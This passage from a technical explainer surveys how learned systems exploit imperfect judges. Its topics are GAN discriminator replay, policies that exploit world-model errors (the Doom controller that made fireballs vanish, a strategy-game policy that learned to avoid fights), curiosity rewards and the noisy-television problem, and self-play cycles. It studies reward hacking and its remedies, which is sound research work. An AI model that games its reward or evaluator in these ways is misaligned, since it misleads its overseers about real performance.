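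The drawback is that the scores depend heavily on the student's current answers. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the student does the reverse. The ideal scores then differ by log 16, or 2.77. If half the student answers in the discriminator's training come from earlier versions that gave A and B equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. Without earlier answers, the discriminator also stops training on bad answers that the student no longer gives, and the student may return to them. Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of each batch from a pool of recent comparisons. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times, and the students' average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with the original method.

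Pfau and Vinyals had tried replaying old outputs in GANs and could not get correct samples even for simple distributions. A discriminator trained on old fakes scores new ones against a mixture of outputs that the generator no longer produces. The pool that Ma and colleagues used went back only about 16 steps, which may have kept this distortion small.

An adversarial judge does not have to learn at every step. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's score to the reward of a model that accompanies musicians. After an initial phase, the discriminator learns only while it gives the model's music more than about a 63 per cent chance of being real.

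The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge trained together can settle into shared errors. It recommends tying the judge to outside evidence of what people prefer or to strong adversarial competition. In the experiments above, the rule-based checker and the teacher's answers both serve this purpose.

### Exploitation without an opponent

A frozen judge has no objective in training, so it cannot be anyone's opponent, and in the ten-action example there is no second learner at all. Exploitation needs only one component that optimizes a score and another that sometimes gets the score wrong:

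score = true value + error

Selecting for high scores selects for both true value and error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better and 2 points overrated. Quality then still improves, but at half the apparent rate. Quality falls, as it did with the counsellor and the story writer, only if the features that raise the score also make the answers worse.

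While a critic is still learning, its objective can conflict with the actor's if the actor exploits its overestimates, because correcting them lowers the actor's score. As with other nested losses, this conflict disappears once the critic is accurate.

So exploitation in a network is poor evidence that its parts have opposed objectives, and an opponent can even prevent exploitation. Freezing a discriminator should stop a generator from jumping between clusters, but in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the same step let exploitation begin.

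## Policies that exploit learned world models

A world model predicts what the environment will do next, whereas a critic predicts only how much reward is still to come. Engineers can therefore use a world model in place of the environment. They can train a policy on imagined experience, with the model predicting the result of each action and the policy responding to that prediction. A sequence of these steps is called a rollout. An agent can also use the model to plan, by trying out several courses of action in it before each real move and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Both uses reduce the need for real experience, which is slow to collect and can be dangerous with robots or cars. But a policy or plan may score well in the model only because of the model's errors, as can also happen with a critic.

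Small errors matter because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of steps. A rollout of 15 steps then has an 86 per cent chance of containing no mistake, but a rollout of 200 steps has only a 13 per cent chance, and one of 500 steps less than 1 per cent. After the first mistake, further mistakes may become more likely, because the model may have to predict from a situation unlike anything in its training data.

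### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition. A transition model assigns probabilities to what follows each action. Two transition models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

under the first model, value of π > value of π′
under the second model, value of π′ > value of π

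A learned world model only approximates the real environment, and a policy trained in it can exploit its errors. For example, a delivery robot might choose between a safe route that always gives a reward of 10 and a risky route that gives 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The true chance of success is 0.1, so the risky route's average reward is 5. If the learned model puts the chance at 0.3, it predicts an average reward of 15. A policy trained in the model will take the risky route and get an average of 5 instead of 10.

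A wrong prediction meets the definition only if it changes the order of the routes. If the model estimated the chance of success at 0.15, it would value the risky route at 7.5, which is too high but still below the value of the safe route. A model that added 100 to the value of every route would be very inaccurate but would not change their order.

With many policies to choose from, though, reversals are very hard to avoid. If the estimate stays at 0.15 and there is a third route that always earns 2, the true values are 10, 5 and 2, and the predicted values are 10, 7.5 and 2. The model still ranks the three routes correctly. But a policy that chooses between the best and worst routes with equal probability earns 6 on average, both in reality and in the model. This is more than the 5 that always taking the risky route really earns, but less than the 7.5 the model predicts for it, so the model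 ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

The paper's main theorem generalizes this to any environment with finitely many situations and actions. It has three conditions:

- The set of policies contains an open subset, which roughly means at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it slightly.
- Neither model gives all the policies the same value.
- The two models do not rank the policies identically.

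Any two such models are exploitable. This is still true if we consider only the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, or only nearly deterministic policies.

The proof depends on how each model's value changes as the action probabilities change. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the slopes of the two values always point the same way, and the models must rank every policy identically.

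The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will arrive at it or that the mistake will be serious. In the example with three routes, the safe route is still the best policy in the model, so a policy trained to the optimum would do no harm.

A 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues shows that, apart from degenerate cases, any finite list of policies allows a second reward function that ranks the policies somewhat differently but reverses no pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such general guarantee. Its counterexample has two situations, each with one correct action that gives a reward of 1. One policy is always correct, one is always wrong, and one is correct in only one of the situations. The first gets the maximum reward, the second gets none, and the third gets something in between, wherever the actions lead.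 Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so the guarantee fails. No policy exploits a model in this example, so it doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable on finite lists. Whether some simple condition would restore the guarantee is an open question.

### A safe horizon

A relaxed definition excludes small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy scores higher by more than ε under the first model and the other scores higher by more than ε under the second. In the original delivery example, both margins are 5, so the models are ε-exploitable for any ε below 5.

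This version does allow a guarantee. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outcomes of the same action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and it measures roughly how many steps ahead matter. The models are not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon is at most

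H = ½ × ( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) )

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so looking about ten times as far ahead requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. A simpler and more cautious rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ).

Some pairs of models reach this limit exactly, so no formula using only ε and δ can improve on it. Typical pairs may stay well below it. For two exploitable pairs at γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, against limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The greater practical difficulty is that δ measures the worst case over every situation and action. A learned model can be accurate almost everywhere but completely wrong in one rare situation, which puts δ close to 1 and shrinks the guaranteed horizon to about 1 + ε steps.

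### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking in the same way, as two reward functions that rank some pair of policies in opposite orders while the environment stays the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, because there is always a reward function that produces the same reversal. In the delivery example, if the chance of success stays at its true value of 0.1 but the payment for success rises to 150, the risky route scores 15 and the safe one 10, the same reversal that the bad prediction produced.

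The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for each press of a left button, and another does the same for a right button. A policy that always presses left is the best under the first and the worst under the second, so the two reward functions are hackable. But neither reward depends on what happens after the press, so errors in predicting the consequences could not change a policy's value under either function, and a perfect world model would not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

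### An agent trained in an imagined Doom

The best-known case of exploitation is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a world model on 10,000 games that a random policy played in a scenario from the video game Doom. In this scenario, monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

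In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the world model from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the real game has no such mechanic. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made it easier to find actions that manipulated the predictions.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random using a setting called the temperature, which controls how widely the model's predictions vary. The table gives average scores over 100 games; a random policy averaged 210 in the real game.

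| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions stops working when the predictions vary. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, which may be why the real score falls again at 1.30.

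The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, the monsters never fire at a temperature of 0.1, whatever the controller does, because a kind of mode collapse left the model unable to generate a shot. Almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum at that temperature, so the controller did not need to find a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the controller moved.

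### Short rollouts and several models

A more widely used remedy is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have less time to build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a situation the agent had actually encountered and continued it for only a few steps. They also trained an ensemble, a group of models that learn from different samples of the data, and picked one at random for each prediction.

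An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five models put the risky route's chance of success at 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Using only the first model, the policy would take that route. The average is 0.12, which makes the risky route worth 6, less than the safe one, so a policy using the average takes the safe route. Like a second critic, an ensemble does not protect against an error that all its members share.

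Janner and colleagues first bounded how much worse a policy could do in reality than in the model. For full-length rollouts, the bound grew with the square of the effective horizon. Even for short rollouts, the bound was best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly the model's errors grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The errors grew more slowly when the model had more data, and when the measured errors were low enough, the bound was best for short rollouts of nonzero length.

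In experiments on a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, but increasing their length from 1 step to 15 during training worked best. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

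Janner and colleagues also looked directly for exploitation. On the one-legged robot, the rewards the model predicted for a policy were highly correlated with the real ones. Across all the robots, the model tended to predict too little reward. If the policies had been exploiting its errors, it should have predicted too much.

### Training on long rollouts

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy on long rollouts, which most researchers avoid. The policy played a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's towers and base. It learned from imagined games of 1,400 steps and never received a gradient from the real game. Kieto tested it in real games against the built-in opponent.

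Two training runs repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model, including the imagined reward and the number of imagined deaths, closely tracked the fall. In the real games, kills and deaths dropped along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safely gathering experience points, and the training objective also penalized deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in training.

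The model's errors were concentrated in the states the policy visited. On its original training data, the model predicted about the right number of tower falls. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, an error in the policy's favour. Retraining the model on the policy's recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To test whether the improvement led to better play, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy trained in the old model won 49.0 per cent of real games, and the one trained in the new model won 58.2 per cent.

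However, some runs collapsed even though they were continuously retraining the model. The collapses ended after Kieto removed the penalty for deaths and added one for moving away from the policy with the best record in real games so far. In a separate comparison, the new penalty prevented the collapse even with the penalty for deaths still in place. The final policy won 70.2 per cent of its real games, up from 33.7 per cent before the continuous retraining began.

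That figure covers only one side of a lopsided game. The built-in opponent wins every time from that side, and no policy won from the other. The loop also played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so the method did not save real experience. Still, a researcher who watched only the two trained components would have missed the failure, because the evidence was in the real game.

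Robotics researchers use similar methods. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) identifies exploitation of the model as the typical failure when policies learn from one. It describes WoVR, a system that limits the depth of its rollouts and keeps updating the model alongside the policy.

### Repairing a model from judgements of realism

Retraining needs new data from the real environment, which may be unavailable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare imagined events instead. Few people can demonstrate how to control a robot, but almost anyone can see that an object should not pass through a wall.

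The question has to be about realism and not success. If a model lets an agent walk through the walls of a maze, a person asked which of two attempts is better may choose the one that cheats, since it reaches the goal sooner. Asked which is more realistic, the same person would reject it. If the model gives two imagined steps the probabilities p and q, the method treats

p / (p + q)

as the probability that a judge will find the first more realistic. Suppose the model gives a step through a wall a probability of 0.6 and a step that the wall blocks 0.2. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the blocked step is then only 0.25. When the judge does prefer it, training changes the model's weights to raise that figure.

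These comparisons contain much less information than direct observations. Models trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match training on 1,000 observed steps. RENEW therefore starts with a trained ensemble and selects situations in which its members disagree. In 10 × 10 mazes, the original models predicted 87.6 per cent of steps correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.2 per cent after 1,600 comparisons in randomly chosen situations, and to 97.2 per cent with RENEW's selection. In 20 × 20 mazes the advantage was smaller, 94.9 per cent against 93.2. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random selection made the model worse, whereas RENEW improved it.

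A program that knew the true rules made every comparison in these tests without mistakes, and no people took part. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' errors and uncertainty but did not train policies to see whether they could still exploit the models. The results show that comparisons can correct a model, but only suggest that this would prevent exploitation.

### A small gap between predicted and actual reward

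Researchers who look for exploitation do not always find it. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) developed a planner that takes five candidate action sequences from a policy and adjusts each one to increase its predicted reward. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Because this planner increases predicted reward directly, it should be good at finding the model's errors.

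Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual rewards on one task, swinging a jointed pendulum upright, and found only small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans after every action, which corrects mistakes before they grow. They caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. In separate tests, planning further ahead sometimes made performance worse, possibly because of errors in the model.

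A small gap is evidence against overestimation, but it doesn't rule out exploitation as defined above. Suppose the delivery robot's model correctly values the risky route at 5 but wrongly values the safe route at 4. The robot takes the risky route and earns 5 on average, as predicted, although the safe route would have earned 10. To detect this error, researchers would have to test policies that the model ranked lower.

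### Opposition on one side only

Janner and colleagues' method trains the model to make the observed events as probable as possible and the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The policy can increase its predicted reward by exploiting the model's errors, but making the policy fail does not improve the model's fit to the observed events. In another experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, on a car-racing game, the model received no reward information, so its training could not have favoured or opposed the controller.

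Correcting the model, like correcting a critic, lowers the policy's score only when the model has overestimated it. Freezing the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, removes even this limited opposition.

The policy can also make the model's predictions worse by moving into situations that the training data do not cover. Janner and colleagues found that the model's errors grew as the policy changed. But the policy benefits only from errors that raise its predicted reward. When researchers train a policy to be curious, they reward it for every prediction error, which puts its objective in direct opposition to the model's.

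## Curiosity: a policy rewarded for a predictor's mistakes

In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent may never find one. A maze might give a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else, so an agent that starts with random moves has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on the exit. Researchers therefore add a curiosity reward, which the agent earns by reaching situations that a second network predicts badly. In the basic form,

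predictor's loss = average squared error in predicting what follows each action
policy's loss = −(the same average)

The two losses sum to zero as long as both averages cover the same experience. If the predictor cuts its error from 0.25 to 0.20, the policy loses 0.05, whichever direction the error was in. A policy trained in a world model, by contrast, loses only when the model corrects an overestimate. Most systems also keep the ordinary reward:

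total reward = task reward + β × prediction error

where β is the weight given to curiosity. The objectives are then only partly opposed, because the policy can gain from the task while the predictor's error falls.

### Schmidhuber's two designs

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a 1990 design that already had this structure. A world model predicts the next input, and an extra output predicts how large the model's error will be. This predicted error is the controller's reward, so the controller learns to choose actions that raise it. As the model learns about a situation, its errors there shrink and so does the reward, and the controller moves on to something less familiar, which Schmidhuber called getting "bored".

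The design fails if part of the environment is random, because the model never stops making errors there and the controller never stops earning rewards for them. Schmidhuber's 1991 design therefore pays for learning progress:

reward = estimated error before the model's update − estimated error after it

Rewarding the policy for reductions in the predictor's error also removes much of the conflict. Over repeated visits to one place, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so the policy receives more reward if the predictor ends up more accurate.

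Schmidhuber tested the new design in an artificial world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random. The test did not include the 1990 design, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the change of reward.

### Whether a GAN is a special case

Schmidhuber (2019) argues that a GAN is the 1990 design in an environment that returns 1 if the controller's output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The generator is the controller, and the discriminator predicts the result. The match is exact for fake images. The correct prediction for a fake is always 0, and the generator's original objective is to maximize the discriminator's loss on fakes, just as a curiosity reward trains the controller to maximize the predictor's error.

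The match is looser for real images, because the generator does not produce them. A predictor that saw only fakes would learn to output 0 for everything, leaving no errors to reward the generator for. Pfau and Vinyals's painting game avoids this by sometimes showing a real image in place of the actor's, but Schmidhuber's 1991 account of the design has no such step. The purposes also differ, since a curious controller is meant to improve the predictor, whereas engineers usually train a GAN for its generator.

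Much of the published dispute concerns another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization. It trains each unit inside a network to differ from a second network's prediction of it, which is based on the other units. Goodfellow and colleagues listed three differences from their GAN:

- Competition alone is enough to train a GAN, whereas predictability minimization adds competition to some other task.
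- A GAN's generator produces a whole image for the other network to judge, whereas predictability minimization compares single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximizes what the other minimizes, whereas predictability minimization is an ordinary optimization problem.

One reviewer of the GAN paper suggested calling the method "inverse PM", according to the reviews published by NIPS, the conference that accepted it. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that predictability minimization (PM) gives each network its own objective, while a GAN has a single value function. Schmidhuber rejects this distinction because predictability minimization also has one network maximize what the other minimizes. The distinction is also weak in practice, because the generator and discriminator no longer share a value function under the altered generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended.

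None of these objections is about the curiosity design. The opposed losses date from 1990, but the GAN is a special case of that design only if you add a supply of real examples to it.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent can visit either a display that shows 0 or 1 at random, like a fair coin, or a room that it can learn to predict. The best prediction for the display is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. The room's error also starts at 0.25 but shrinks by 10 per cent with each visit. After 22 visits, it is less than a tenth of the display's. Endless visits to the room would earn a total reward of only 2.5, the same as ten visits to the display. The policy therefore ends up at the display.

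Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a set showing static. The predictor's best response is to output 0.5 for the display, and the policy's best response is to stay at the display, so the two have reached a Nash equilibrium rather than failed to converge. Stable weights are therefore not evidence that two components have compatible objectives. An ideal GAN reaches a similar equilibrium, where the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5, but in a GAN this means the generator has succeeded.

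### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. They compared predictors that worked on raw pixels with predictors that worked on three kinds of features, which are more compact descriptions of the screen. One kind came from a fixed random network. Another, called inverse-dynamics features, came from a network that learned to infer the agent's last action from the screens before and after it.

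Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features in 70 per cent. Agents that used raw pixels as features did badly in every environment. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

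Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games partly because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Dying usually sends the agent back to the start, where the predictor already makes few mistakes, so the agent learns to stay alive. But random play is an easy baseline to beat, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis*, curious agents did worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television that the agent could switch to a random channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The researchers had not seen this problem in the ordinary games, but they warn that it can occur even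 without true randomness, because a predictor that is too simple or lacks necessary information will also keep making errors.

### Remedies and their loopholes

Rewarding the policy for learning progress solves the coin example. The room gives a reward of 0.025 on the first visit, 0.0225 on the second and 0.25 over all visits, while the display gives an average reward of zero once the predictor has settled on 0.5. But measuring progress can take a lot of computation. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate how large the predictor's error would have been before its latest update, and compare the logarithms of the two errors.

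Because the reward uses a logarithm, a room whose error kept shrinking by 10 per cent would give a reward of about 0.105 on every visit, even after the error had become negligible. In practice, errors eventually level off. A policy could also exploit forgetting if learning about one room made the predictor forget another. It could then alternate between the two rooms and be rewarded repeatedly as the predictor relearned the same things.

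Inverse-dynamics features are meant to limit prediction to things the agent can affect. They can leave out a television in the background, because its pictures reveal nothing about the agent's actions. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails once the agent has a remote control. The picture then helps reveal whether the agent pressed the button, so the features include it, even though the next picture is still unpredictable.

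This weakness motivated random network distillation, introduced later that year in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The predictor is trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network for the current screen, instead of predicting what will happen next. The same screen always has the same correct answer, so the coin display stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the answers for 0 and 1. However, a television that shows a new picture every time can keep producing reward, because its screens remain unfamiliar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the method's reward does not fall at a well-defined rate with repeated visits.

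Hou and colleagues compared these rewards in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached. In a second version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table also includes two other methods. One rewards disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. For a coin flip, this disagreement should fade as the predictors all settle on 0.5. The other, from *How to Stay Curious*, subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the prediction error.

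| Reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics features did badly with noise, as expected from the remote-control argument. Learning progress did best with noise, but its lead over ensemble disagreement was small compared with the variation between its five runs. Without noise, it reached fewer cells than either ensemble disagreement or inverse-dynamics features. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

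### Curiosity rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers increasingly alike, so some researchers reward unusual ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps that the model gave a low probability. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for whole answers that the model was unlikely to give. CDE also uses disagreement among several critics, as *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains.

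A language model can produce surprising text at any time, much as an agent with a remote control can change the picture. Suppose the reward is the average of −log p over the words of an answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. Ten words with a probability of 0.2 each would score 1.61. Nine ordinary words with a probability of 0.5 each and one bizarre word with a probability of 0.00001 would score 1.78, so one nonsense word could make a mostly ordinary answer score higher than a consistently unusual one.

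Both methods guard against this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* adds a penalty that stops a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the reward. *CDE* caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so a wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, however strange it is. *CDE* also reduces the weight of curiosity as training goes on.

When a model is rewarded for its own surprise, the same model chooses the answers and supplies the probabilities used to measure surprise, so it is not opposed to a separate predictor. Training on a rewarded answer makes that answer more likely and therefore less surprising next time. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four features of traditional curiosity methods: a predictor that can learn, updates from current experience, a reward based on improvement, and actions chosen with that reward in mind. A bonus for surprise alone is not based on improvement,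 because the model can earn the bonus without improving its predictions.

Uncertainty can also guide a system without being a reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, when an agent is uncertain about an unfamiliar phone app, it looks up information and compiles a reference card for the app.

### Exploration while errors remain learnable

A policy that seeks out a predictor's errors also collects the data needed to correct them. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could keep exploiting the same flaws in its learned simulation of Doom because the model was frozen. A curious agent acts in the real environment while its predictor keeps learning, so an error the predictor can learn to correct soon stops producing reward, and the policy has to find other errors. If researchers froze the predictor, the policy would tend to settle wherever the remaining errors were largest.

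The clearest success was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, the best earlier methods had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues' best agent, trained on both random network distillation and the game's score, often found 22. Agents trained on curiosity alone consistently found more than half, and one run found 21. They collected some of the game's rewards because they needed items such as keys to reach new rooms. But their scores were not consistently high, since they had no reason to repeat an action once its results became predictable.

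## Self-play in games: cycles, forgetting and untested weaknesses

In self-play, too, the opponent keeps changing, and an agent can beat each new opponent without becoming stronger. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors always switches to the move that beats its previous version. It goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. The fourth version is the same as the first, and every version loses to one of the three moves.

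### Transitive and cyclic games

Let p(v, w) be the result for an agent with weights v against one with weights w, for instance v's chance of winning minus one half. If the two players have the same options, swapping them only reverses the sign:

p(v, w) = −p(w, v)

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define two extreme kinds of game:

transitive: p(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)
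cyclic: for every v, the average of p(v, w) over all opponents w is 0

Here f is a rating. In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves equally against all of them. In a cyclic game, losses to some opponents cancel out wins against others.

Every symmetric zero-sum game is provably the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The transitive part comes from the agents' ratings, where an agent's rating is its average result against the whole population. The cyclic part is what the ratings don't explain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that no other split meets both definitions. For example, a game with three agents has both parts if A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time.

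| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| **C** | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

From the ratings alone, A should beat C 70 per cent of the time. The cyclic part adds 30 percentage points to A's chance of beating B, B's chance of beating C and C's chance of beating A, so C beats A 60 per cent of the time. A training method that always moved to an agent that beats the current one would go from C to B to A and then back to C, the lowest-rated of the three.

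The split depends on which agents are in the population. Without C, the game between A and B looks purely transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems simply worse than the others may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed.

Self-play works well when a game is close to transitive. In the Elo rating system, used in chess and Go, the chance P of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, and its slope is proportional to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 for equal players but about 0.01 for a player who wins 99 per cent of the time. A learner therefore gets the largest gradient from playing a copy of itself and almost none from playing a much weaker opponent.

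### How one set of weights can hold a conflict

If v plays itself, the formula above gives p(v, v) = −p(v, v), so the result must be zero. It is zero for every v, so its total derivative is zero too:

slope in the first player's weights + slope in the second player's weights = 0

Following this total would never change the weights, so self-play follows only the first slope, as in *GameSmith*. The cancellation is a practical risk in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of a group of outputs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the learning signal from the game is exactly zero if researchers score each output in both roles within one group, because the output earns r in one role and −r in the other. Giving each role its own copy of the policy avoids this.

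Let g(v) be the slope that self-play does follow. When v changes, g changes for two reasons, because both the learner and its opponent have changed:

Jacobian of g = H + M

H contains the second derivatives in the learner's own weights, and is symmetric like any Hessian. The entry of M in row i and column j is the mixed derivative: how much the slope for the learner's weight i changes when the opponent's weight j changes. To see what M looks like, differentiate both sides of p(v, w) = −p(w, v) with respect to weight i of v and weight j of w. On the left, weight i belongs to the first player and weight j to the second. On the right, they have changed places. Setting w = v gives

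M(i, j) = −M(j, i)

so M is antisymmetric. H and M are therefore the two parts into which Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game.

In a transitive game, M is zero and self-play simply climbs the rating f. If M is not zero everywhere, g is not the slope of any single function, even though there is only one set of weights. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which each agent is a point in a disc and

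p(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Self-play then moves v in the direction (v₂, −v₁), so the weights circle the centre, as in the game f = xy. Three evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

Self-play might overlook a cycle if it compares only similar agents. Cebra and Strang (2024) show in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that groups of similar competitors approach a perfect ranking on average, if results depend smoothly on their traits. For agents a small distance d apart, differences in rating are generally proportional to d, while the cyclic part of their results is proportional to d², so making agents ten times more similar shrinks the rating differences tenfold and the cyclic part a hundredfold. Successive versions of one agent can therefore look perfectly ranked even if a very different opponent beats them all. However,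 where small changes in traits barely affect the rating, the cyclic part can dominate even among near-copies.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Researchers who evolve computer programs met these problems long before GANs. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, and each program's survival depends on its results against the other side. In an early success, Hillis evolved sorting programs against tests that evolved to defeat them. Three common failures of this method have close counterparts in GANs.

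| Failure | Between competing players | In a GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Old strategies return in a repeating order | The generator jumps from cluster to cluster as the discriminator responds |
| Forgetting | A player stops meeting an old opponent and loses the ability to beat it | The discriminator stops seeing old fakes, which can then fool it again |
| Disengagement | One side wins so completely that neither gets a useful signal | The discriminator rejects every fake with near certainty, leaving the generator almost no gradient |

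In the extreme case of disengagement, one side loses 1,000 games out of 1,000. It gets −1 for every game, so the rewards do not show which of its moves were less bad. The winner gets +1 every time, so it learns nothing either.

Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) draw a similar comparison in *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, matching loss of gradients in coevolution to vanishing gradients in GANs, and focusing, in which a population specializes against its current opponents, to mode collapse. They also tested coevolution on a toy GAN whose generator had to find the centres of two bell curves. Using populations of ten and random changes instead of gradients, coevolution consistently found them.

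Balduzzi and colleagues' split of a game into ratings and cycles does not apply to a GAN, because a GAN is not a symmetric game and two generators cannot play each other. In both self-play and GANs, though, each side's learning changes what the other side has to learn.

### Training against a pool of opponents

The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is to keep training against old opponents. In fictitious self-play, the agent learns the best reply to an equal mixture of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, this mixture gradually approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, which is the equilibrium. The mixture converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in general, but the latest version may still be easy to beat.

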